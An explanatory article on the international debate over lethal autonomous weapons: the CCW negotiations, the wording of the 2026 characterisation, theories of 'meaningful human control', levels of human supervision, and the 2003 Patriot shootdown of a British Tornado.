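# Banning only autonomous weapons with very little human control: the middle position and the dispute over "meaningful human control"

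## The weapons, the law and the forum

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether some of them should be illegal, and the main question is how much control people must keep over them. Some states would ban every autonomous weapon that lacks "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and means to decide on and limit the use of force. Others would ban only weapons under almost no human control and regulate the rest. Russia and the United States, among others, think the existing law of armed conflict is enough.

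UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In September 2026 the states in the Geneva talks agreed to characterise them as systems that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

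### A ship's gun and a loitering drone

The crew of a Reaper, a remotely piloted American aircraft, sit in a ground station, watch video from its cameras, choose a target and fire. They have seen the specific target before they decide to strike it. A person using an autonomous weapon decides earlier, by switching on a machine that attacks whatever matches its target profile, a set of sensed features such as a speed, a shape or a radio signal. That person cannot know in advance exactly which object the weapon will strike, or when.

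The Phalanx, an old example, is a rapid-fire gun with its own radars that many navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it tracks objects flying towards the ship, computes from their speed and course whether they are a threat, and fires. Navies accept a gun that fires without an order because a sea-skimming missile may hit little more than a minute after it is first detected. In *Increasing Complexity* (2023), the Dutch peace organisation PAX explains why such defensive systems cause relatively little alarm. The users are beside the weapon, so they understand the surroundings, notice when these change, and can adjust the weapon or switch it off. The target profile is also simple, a projectile in the sky, so the operator has a fair idea of what might set the weapon off.

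The Harpy, an Israeli drone of the type called a loitering munition, also has a simple target profile, the signal of an air-defence radar. But its users launch it from a truck towards an area that may be far beyond their sight. It circles there, for hours if necessary, until its antenna picks up a matching signal, then dives on the transmitter and explodes. By then an ambulance may have parked next to the radar, and nobody at the launch site would know.

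Not every loitering munition works like this. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes some attacks in which an operator on the ground locates the target and others in which onboard sensors do. When an operator chooses the target, the drone is in effect a remotely piloted weapon, so two drones that look identical can fall on opposite sides of the definition. Autonomy also does not require artificial intelligence. Fixed instructions are enough, as UNODA points out, and even a landmine acts by itself once a soldier has armed it. AI changes the range of things a profile can describe. PAX lists AI among the developments that have raised the legal and ethical stakes, along with more complex target recognition, greater mobility, and swarms of cooperating systems.

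### In, on and out of the loop

People in this debate often classify weapons by the human's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A human is in the loop if the weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target, as with the Reaper. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, as with a ship's Phalanx in automatic mode. The human is out of the loop if nobody intervenes after activation, as with the Harpy.

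Delegates and the specialists who advise them have found these labels too coarse, partly because a label shows that a person is present but not whether that person can do anything. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, supervision "on the loop" requires the operator to have awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. Yet the label "on the loop" covers both a Phalanx crew, who have the controls and can see the sky but have very little time, and an operator watching fifty drones on one screen, who might have plenty of time but no real grasp of what any of them is about to hit.

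Requiring human approval can also provide little control. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey told delegates that a person who has to approve an attack selected by a program does not look for information against it. He said that a person with only a short time to veto an attack tends to accept the evidence already there. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A weapon that requires human approval could therefore, when its operator is busy, be under weaker control than a ship's gun whose crew only supervise it.

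The labels also concern the last moment before firing, but much human judgement comes earlier. A case study on the ICRC's blog (2018) describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound that other people chose beforehand. The surroundings of a planned target still change as soldiers, enemies and bystanders act, so people have things to check from the search for the target through to the assessment of the damage. If planning counts as part of human control over the F-16's bombs, the limits that a commander sets on a Harpy should arguably count for something too.

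That argument can be taken too far, though. Under a Dutch proposal known as the "wider loop", commanders would exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) considered this overly permissive and other proposals overly restrictive. They thought the proposals shared the mistake of seeking one formula for every weapon and every use of it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who addressed the Geneva talks in 2019, likewise classed "in the loop" and its variants as "too simple", but warned that a detailed account of each weapon in each context would be far too complex. He wanted general principles of human control. The three labels also don't help answer a question that the chair of the talks was asking delegations by 2025, which was whether people could exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the system selects its target (Reaching Critical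 Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

### Three rules that bind people

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, covers every weapon, whatever its technology. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction allows attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects, so they may fire on a tank but not on a soldier who is surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so a commander may not destroy a full apartment block to eliminate one radio on its roof. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack when the facts change. For example, a pilot about to bomb a bridge must hold fire if a school class walks onto it.

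All three depend on circumstances, which can change after a weapon is launched. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a military objective while it carries them and is protected again once it returns to civilian use, but it looks the same to a sensor. The status of a warship or a military radar changes less easily, so the ICRC considers autonomous attacks on such objects much less risky. But it finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers.

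States largely agree that a machine cannot itself violate IHL. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in wording the expert group provisionally accepted, places IHL's obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". The rule of proportionality, for example, binds the officer who launches a Harpy, not the Harpy itself. The legal question is therefore less whether the machine can tell a soldier from a farmer than whether the people who used it knew enough, when they had to decide, to expect a lawful result.

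Governments draw opposite conclusions from the same premise. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, described the case for new rules to the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin (2026) in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. He said some states see a gap in accountability because the law addresses states and individuals, while a machine selects the targets. Russia sees no gap. According to a machine-made transcript of a September 2026 preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that IHL already applies in full, that human control is an important part of complying with it, and that each state should choose the forms of control for itself. He added that such weapons could reduce the harm done by war. Russia's reply has some force as a statement of what the law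 covers, but it does little to help the officer at the launch site work out how much he must know before he launches.

### The convention and its veto

States debate autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which was adopted on 10 October 1980 and entered into force in 1983, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. The main treaty sets out how the convention operates, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols that states have attached to it. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The 1995 laser protocol is the nearest precedent for a ban on future autonomous weapons, because states agreed on it before anyone had used the lasers.

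Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference on it, open to all states. The parties can also take up a proposal at one of their review conferences, held about every five years. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. A state joining the CCW must accept at least two protocols and may decline the others, so acceptance varies by protocol. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) shows that, by March 2025, 121 of the 128 parties had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments and 99 had accepted the one on explosive remnants.

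Article 8 does not mention consensus, but the parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can veto a proposal. A government that would never join a protocol on autonomous weapons can still stop the others from negotiating one in this forum. The veto also applies to the timetable. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the parties gave the expert group seven days of meetings in 2019 instead of ten at Russia's insistence.

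The expert group, formally the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, grew out of informal meetings that the parties held from 2014 to 2016. It is open to all parties, and other states, international organisations and campaigners also attend. It adopted guiding principles in 2019 and ended a round of work in April 2021 without a substantive report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. From 2024 it worked on successive drafts by the chair, known as the "rolling text", and on 4 September 2026 it adopted a report by consensus. The review conference that closed on 21 November 2026 gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and postponed the choice between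 a binding protocol and a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Two tiers and four positions

Most proposals for new rules now take a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The CCW has already done something similar in its amended protocol on mines, which bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find and permits mines without a self-destruct mechanism only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas.

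The two-tier design does not settle where the line between prohibited and regulated weapons should run. According to UNODA, in 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work "without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used" lawfully under IHL, and would regulate all other types. The ban could be read as covering only weapons that meet both conditions, or as covering weapons that meet either one, which would make it much wider.

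| Position | What it would ban | What happens to other autonomous weapons | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all such weapons | Every fully autonomous weapon | None would remain | Pakistan (in 2013) |
| Wide ban with regulation | Weapons without meaningful human control, often also weapons that target people | New limits on their use | Brazil, Mexico |
| Narrow ban with regulation | Weapons outside nearly all human control, or that could never be used lawfully | New rules, with more left to each state | France, China |
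| Existing law only | Nothing new | IHL as it stands, perhaps with voluntary norms | Russia, United States |

The table simplifies states' positions, and states move between its rows. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, before the Geneva talks began, and ten years later proposed a treaty combining prohibitions with regulations. States in the same row can also want different things. In the wide-ban camp of 2021, Brazil, Chile and Mexico spoke of weapons that make life-and-death decisions or lack human control, while an informal Group of 10 that included Argentina and the Philippines expressly named anti-personnel systems, as Human Rights Watch (2021) reported.

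The rows also leave out the legal form of the rules. A government may accept a list of prohibitions in a political declaration and refuse the same list in a treaty. At the November conference, the United States and Russia both opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but their positions differed slightly because the United States preferred voluntary norms. Lex International, a Geneva-based funder of policy work, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations, according to an AFP report published by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

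The positions in the two bottom rows are closer than they look. In 2019 the expert group, including Russia and the United States, agreed by consensus that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of use in accordance with international humanitarian law. A new instrument with a narrow ban in those words would contain a prohibition that the states in the bottom row already accept.

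## Which weapons the rules would cover

Because a ban covers only weapons that meet its definition of an autonomous weapon, a government that wants a narrow ban can either ask for one openly or accept a strict-sounding ban and narrow the definition. If a treaty required meaningful human control over every autonomous weapon but defined such weapons as machines built to kill people, it would not cover the Harpy, which is built to destroy radars, even though nobody chooses the particular radar it hits. A treaty with a weaker standard of control but a broader definition might restrict the Harpy more.

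In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called the draft definition the foundation for all the provisions that followed and urged states not to narrow it. Ireland had wanted to start with a broad definition and settle in later negotiations which weapons to ban, regulate or leave out, according to Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. Turkey and India worried that the definition could cover missiles they do not regard as autonomous, according to a machine-made transcript of the expert group's session on 31 August 2026 (United Nations, 2026). France told the same session that a weapon outside the definition would still be subject to IHL, which is true, but any new rules would not apply to it.

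The group settled its description of a lethal autonomous weapon system on 4 September, in paragraph 25 of its report. States call it a "characterisation", a working description that later negotiators may change. As Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!, such a system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The whole must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", without an operator stepping in.

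### Weapons and the networks around them

An autonomous weapon can consist of several separate objects, such as a launcher on one vehicle and the radar and computer on others. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS covered such weapons with the phrase "functionally integrated combination". The adopted text replaces this with "operating together". Brazil and Pakistan accepted the change because they read the new words as also covering systems spread over separate units.

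Sari thinks the new wording covers more. "Functionally integrated" suggested that a component belongs to the system only if the weapon needs it to work. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station is not part of the weapon system. "Operating together" does not require such dependence. He also describes a network in which one sensor notices a possible target, software elsewhere processes the data, and another unit fires. Different machines may do each job in the next attack, so it may be impossible to say beforehand what the weapon system consists of. Read literally, the word "capable" could cover any sensor that might contribute to such an attack, even if it never does. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the states that have joined it to check whether new weapons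 are lawful. Sari points out that they might now have to review equipment that is not a weapon, and he finds it unclear whether anyone intended this.

The chair had explained on 31 August that the new formula "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, and the United Arab Emirates also thought the new wording might be broader. But Israel welcomed the change because it had found "functionally integrated" ambiguous and potentially too broad.

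Ordinary military usage may narrow the gap. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that Australian and Danish guidance treats a weapon system as the weapon plus the equipment it needs to function as intended. Officials who read paragraph 25 that way would exclude the weather station, though the words "operating together" do not require them to.

### Capability and purpose

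The December draft covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target. On 31 August the chair tried a version in which the components operate together "to" do these things. Ireland objected that "to" could refer to what the designers intended rather than what the system might do. Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan also wanted to restore "can", while Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more clearly to their functions.

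China, which has its own list of five characteristics for the weapons it would ban, proposed a much narrower test that would cover only systems designed primarily to kill people. Its delegate argued that a broader definition would include devices for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, because these might kill someone in extreme circumstances. The chair answered that armies often use weapons in ways their designers did not intend. He gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks.

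The adopted text uses the words "is capable of". Before the group adopted it, the chair read out his understanding of the paragraph, and the United Nations has also published a machine-made transcript of this. He said that capability governs the whole description, including the manner of engagement. He added that a system's primary function and the purpose it was designed for do not matter, and that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms without adopting them. When he invited delegations to speak, only Turkey did. Its delegate did not contest the point, but she stressed that the characterisation was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings.

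That record will help anyone interpreting the paragraph, but it is a statement by the chair, and a government could reopen the question when states negotiate an actual instrument. If states keep the capability test, a state could not remove a weapon from the definition by labelling it defensive or saying it was meant for use against equipment. The test also makes a weapon's status depend partly on its software, which an outside inspector would find hard to examine.

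### The dispute over "identify"

When a Harpy matches a signal to its library of radar signatures, commits to that radar and dives, these steps roughly correspond to identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Paragraph 25 joins the three functions with "and", so a weapon counts as autonomous only if the machine can perform all of them. A government could argue that its weapon is not autonomous if it could show that a person performs one of the three.

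The expert group's 2019 wording was less demanding. It referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target", so autonomy in any one of these functions was enough. According to Sari, a draft of August 2024 replaced "or" with "and", a draft of November 2024 used "identify and/or select, and engage", and in May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it.

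At an online consultation that month, Israel, South Korea and Singapore asked to restore the word "identify". The United States supported them, arguing that states had already agreed in 2019 that identification was an essential characteristic, although the 2019 wording did not require a weapon to perform every function. According to Varella, Austria objected that only one of the five loitering munitions in a background paper by the chair would count as an autonomous weapon if "identify" returned. But the United States told the same meeting that loitering munitions can generally identify their targets.

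These two claims are hard to reconcile unless the delegations meant different things by the word. Sari finds five meanings in the group's debates:

- detecting an object with a sensor
- matching an object against a stored target profile
- confirming that an object is the very target a person chose earlier
- drawing up the profile before the mission
- judging that the object is a lawful target

A Harpy detects radars and matches their signals to a target profile, but people draw up that profile, and the Harpy makes no legal judgement. If "identify" meant drawing up the profile or making a legal judgement, a government could claim that the Harpy identifies nothing and so falls outside the definition. The ICRC warned of this at the May consultation. It said that people do most of the work of setting targets in advance, so a definition that counted this work as identification would exclude most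 or all of the weapons of concern.

In September 2025 the ICRC suggested defining identification as scanning an environment and matching a person or object against a profile. The December draft restored "identify" without that definition, but added that a system still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The June 2026 draft widened this to cover people who design, program or otherwise determine a set of potential targets. That clause largely addresses the ICRC's concern, because the Harpy would still meet the definition even if engineers and officers wrote its whole library of signals.

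South Africa made a late proposal to use the words "positively identify", to introduce an element of certainty and reliability, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript for the morning of 31 August. Taken literally, though, this could have excluded from the rules the weapons that are worst at telling targets apart. The adopted wording does not include "positively".

Sari would drop the list and return to "select and engage", counting identification as part of selection. He thinks people and machines share both functions even in a truly autonomous weapon, so he finds it more useful to ask which targeting tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine.

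### Contact mines

A contact mine kills without any further human decision, but states have largely treated it as separate from autonomous weapons. The United States gave two reasons in May 2025: such mines have historically been unable to identify a target, because they explode when something touches them, and specific rules on land and naval mines already exist. South Korea made similar remarks. Sari's analysis supports the first reason, since a mine that reacts to pressure applies no criteria and does not choose between alternatives.

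The ICRC was uneasy about excluding the most archaic weapons triggered by their surroundings, because these are likely to be the most indiscriminate. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, feared that insisting on the word "identify" would limit the definition to extremely complex, futuristic systems.

The existing rules on mines make it tolerable to exclude them. But the American argument about identification works only for simple mines. A mine that compared the sound of a passing ship with a stored profile before exploding would identify its target in the sense that now dominates the debate, so excluding it would need a different justification.

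### Loss of life

The word "lethal" has been in the group's mandate from the start, but states never agreed on what it added. The May 2025 draft defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person. The chair removed that definition in September 2025 as unnecessary. The December draft mentioned loss of life only in a sub-paragraph, under which a system still counts if someone uses it merely to injure people or damage objects.

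In the last week of talks, the chair proposed adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence and told delegations he needed the phrase to get consensus. South Korea, Israel, Japan and Greece supported it. Panama asked what would happen if a civilian attacked by an autonomous weapon lost a limb but survived. Denmark pointed out that the IHL rules on weapons do not require a weapon to be lethal, and Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude cyber weapons and less-lethal weapons (United Nations, 2026, transcript for 1 September). Switzerland suggested "with force" instead, and Brazil suggested "physical force".

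A weapon needs only the ability to kill to meet the group's definition, although the phrase the group adopted, "in a way that results in loss of life", seems to require a death. This is because "capable of", in the chair's statement of 4 September, governs the manner of engagement. That reading removes most of the difficulty Pakistan had raised when it warned against focusing on outcomes, which was that nobody could tell whether a weapon met the definition until it had fired. The person who lost a limb would be the victim of a lethal autonomous weapon if the weapon could have killed. A Harpy also qualifies, because an explosion that destroys a radar can kill the crew beside it.

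The opening sentence now includes a condition that was not in the December draft. Most weapons with explosives or bullets will meet it, so it matters more for systems that cannot kill, such as a drone that could only throw a net over another drone.

### Without intervention

The December draft required that no human operator intervene "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identification, selection and engagement. The adopted text refers more generally to a human operating the system. A government might therefore argue that an operator who corrects a drone's route has intervened, even if the drone then finds its own target. The capability test weakens that argument, because a drone that could have completed the attack without the correction still fits the description.

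Supervision alone does not exclude a weapon from the definition either. A ship's Phalanx in automatic mode can attack while its crew watch and do nothing, so it appears to be covered. Czechia did not want the text to cover automatic defensive systems that have very little time to respond, such as missile defences and the active protection systems on armoured vehicles. The United Kingdom had argued in 2018 that a Phalanx detects targets within parameters set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. That distinction is difficult to maintain if matching an object to a profile and firing at it is enough to meet the definition.

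The rules would not cover software that only recommends targets. Sari describes Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. People then decide whether to attack. SIPRI concluded that the group's draft characterisation would not cover such tools, and Australia said it was not meant to. Some delegations saw a loophole, because a system that needs a person to approve each target would not count as autonomous even if that person approved everything it proposed.

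### Targets that people have already chosen

The clause that keeps the Harpy within the definition worried states with homing missiles, because if a missile can count as autonomous even when people set its target, many weapons already in service might count too. The drafters therefore added an exclusion in March 2026. Under the June version, a system falls outside the definition when the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

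The word "group" was disputed because it could be read to include "all enemy tanks". Bangladesh and others asked for "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target. The chair preferred "specific group of targets". He argued that the alternative made the word "group" superfluous, since it would treat every member as an individual target. After long talks during the breaks, Norway's delegate gave a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road as an example of what the chair's phrase would exclude.

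On 4 September the chair recorded the same distinction. People determine a specific group when they pick it out themselves, as with a particular formation. If they name only a class, and the machine decides which objects in that class to attack, the system still meets the definition. The table applies this distinction and the rest of paragraph 25 to some typical cases.

| Weapon and use | Who or what chooses the target | Would it probably count? |
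|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one known radar | The crew | No |
| Drone sent against a convoy that an officer has found | The officer chooses the convoy | No |
| Drone sent after three known fighters in different places | An officer names them, but they are not one group | Yes, on Norway's reading |
| Harpy sent to search an area for radars | The Harpy, within a class | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun, within a class | Yes |
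| Contact mine | Nobody; it reacts to touch | No |

The exclusion does not fit easily with the capability test. Some drones can either search for a class of targets or attack one that an operator has marked. Such a drone can always choose its own targets, so it seems always to count under the capability test. But the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack, which suggests that the drone counts only on some missions. The chair asked delegations to read all parts of the paragraph together, but that does not settle which part prevails.

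States also disagreed about how long a human's choice of target remains valid. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. The chair proposed that people should have to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target, to address weapons that lie dormant after someone has set their targets. Singapore replied that nobody can determine that moment even for ordinary missiles and torpedoes, because targets move. Turkey complained that a second condition would bring more weapons into the definition, while Nigeria feared that the same wording would exclude more.

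The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States "the timing of the attack". Singapore then proposed that personnel need only take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil rejected this as too weak, since a state could still exclude a weapon because someone had chosen its target, even if the operators knew nothing about the conditions in which it would strike. When the chair recorded the group's understanding of the exclusion on 4 September, he explained who must determine the targets but did not mention timing or circumstances.

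## Levels of human control

A Phalanx crew has far more control over its weapon than the people who launch a Harpy, although both weapons appear to fit the expert group's definition. Anyone who wants to ban only some autonomous weapons therefore has to compare degrees of control. Many attempts to do so start from the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013.

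### The origin of "meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But his ministry's 2011 guidance said that if an unmanned aircraft could look for a certain type of target and report what it found, it would be "only a small technical step" to let it fire without asking anyone. The ministry thought this would be legal if the control system properly assessed distinction and proportionality. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the group Article 36 pointed out the contradiction and urged the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 coined the term, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Other experts had already warned about the loss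 of human control over lethal force in a 2010 statement from Berlin.

Article 36 set three conditions. The people who plan and launch an attack need information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, and the harm the weapon will do there. One of them must start the attack with a positive action, and they must be accountable for the outcome. The word "individual" also mattered, because the group thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went from one attack to another and each needed a fresh look at the target and its surroundings. It also said that setting limits on a weapon's mission cannot be enough by itself, because somebody always sets some limits. This rejected in advance an argument close to one that several governments now make.

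Three years later, in a paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016) based the phrase on two premises. A machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, does not really control anything. Richard Moyes, who prepared the paper, then listed four elements of control, which an officer about to launch a Harpy could use as a checklist. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, so the officer should know which signals will set the drone off and what it will do if it breaks down. Second, the officer needs accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place, including whether civilians are nearby. Third, a person has to judge and act in time, and because information about a place goes out of date, somebody may need to be able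 to call off a drone that circles for hours. Finally, the officer must be accountable, and in Moyes's view so must the people who built and maintained the drone and those who supplied the information.

Moyes did not say how much of each element is enough, so two governments can endorse all four and still disagree about the Harpy. He told critics who found "meaningful" vague, fairly, that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states worked out what control they required.

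His legal argument concerns the size of an attack. IHL requires people to judge each attack separately. One attack may involve many shots at many objects, but it must have some limits in space and time. If a commander could treat a week of drone strikes across a province as a single attack, one judgement at the start about the likely overall results could cover individual strikes that would have been unlawful by themselves. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would gradually broaden the idea of an attack in this way. He argued that national legal reviews would not prevent this, because the weapons would undermine the tests that the reviewers apply.

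### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the theory they thought diplomats and engineers lacked. The two philosophers borrowed from work on free will. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could respond to reasons. A man with agoraphobia may see that he should go outside to help an injured stranger, but his phobia stops him, so the process behind his behaviour does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which soldiers act, so soldiers and weapon together have to meet two similar conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

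Tracking means that the system responds to morally relevant facts and to the reasons of the people behind it. It would have to detect any children at the target, and not report any if there were none. It would also have to behave differently if what it found gave the commander a reason to change the plan. The condition covers situations that have not yet happened, so a system that has been right every time so far can still fail it. The philosophers mention image-recognition software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. The software did well, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

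Tracing means that responsibility for what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who helped design or use it and who properly understood it. This person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. If an operator could not have known about a defect in a weapon, responsibility may lie with its designers or inspectors instead.

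This account is looser than Article 36's in that it does not require anybody to approve each attack, and the reasons that a weapon tracks can be those of its designers, its programmers or even lawmakers. In other respects it is very demanding. A person who approves targets without understanding what the system can do contributes nothing to tracing. A Harpy would probably not meet the tracking condition, since an ambulance parked beside the radar would give its users a reason to stop but would not change what the drone does. The users could answer that they had sent it somewhere an ambulance was unlikely to be, and the philosophers allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability. The philosophers also accept that people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and that a weapon under meaningful control can still serve a bad purpose. The theory therefore seems more useful for identifying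 weapons that are out of control than for confirming that others are under control.

### A ladder of control

A more practical way to compare weapons is by how they divide the work between a person and a program. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts five levels from research on how people supervise machines. It does not list limits set before launch as a separate level, but the table does because many governments now discuss them.

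| Level of control | Who picks the target, and when | What the person has to go on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses | A person, before each attack | An up-to-date view of the target area | Stress or haste spoils the person's judgement |
| Person chooses from a list | A program suggests several targets, then a person picks one | The suggestions, plus whatever the person checks | The person takes the top suggestion |
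| Person approves | A program picks one target, then waits for a yes | One proposal and the evidence for it | The person does not look for evidence against it |
| Person can veto | A program picks a target and attacks unless someone objects | An alert and, often, very little time | Time runs out, and the attack goes ahead |
| Limits set before launch | A program, within limits that people set earlier | A forecast of what the weapon will meet | The area changes, or the limits were too loose |
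| No role after activation | A program, at any time | Only what was known at activation | Nobody is there to notice a mistake |

Sharkey considers only the top level ideal. He would accept a list if the operator has the time and attention to examine each suggestion, but he rejects approval, veto and full autonomy. He argues from psychology that people under pressure fall back on fast, automatic thinking, which leads them to settle on one interpretation and ignore missing evidence. An operator may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or see a man firing a gun and not notice the wolf going after his goats. In rejecting approval, he relies on an experiment that the engineer Mary Cummings published in 2006, using a display for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those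 recommendations were wrong.

Sharkey's verdicts would rule out a ship's Phalanx in automatic mode, which few governments want to ban. His conditions for meaningful control also include "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", which a gun crew shelling a position beyond the horizon would often lack. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini keep his levels of control but would let the required level depend on the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. Such a rule might allow supervision with an override for a gun that protects a ship from missiles, but require a person to choose each target for a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the higher levels the default and allow exceptions only by international agreement, to stop governments from exempting whatever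 they like.

They also described the veto level more generously than Sharkey did, saying that a supervisor can override the program's choices but not that the time to do so is restricted. Both descriptions fit real weapons, but a supervisor with ten minutes and a good camera has far more control than one with five seconds and a symbol on a screen. Sharkey's bottom level is just as broad. It covers both a Harpy that searches an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes and one that searches a city all day, although people have restricted the first much more tightly. Several of the governments that want a narrow ban would keep the first kind, so for them the bottom level needs the most detail.

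### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can work at two of these levels. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but relied on it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because people could not react fast enough, and the experience left it overconfident.

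In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They launched a missile that killed both airmen. They had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

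The British inquiry found that Patriot training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. Several earlier problems also contributed. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met them as it began to descend. The battery had not loaded one of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about.

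Sharkey, who dates the Patriot shootdowns to 2004, cites them as an example of errors made when people have little time to veto an attack. However, the Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch, which sounds more like approval. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. Whichever mode the battery was in, a person could have prevented the attack and did not, and the choices that made the Tornado look like a missile came earlier.

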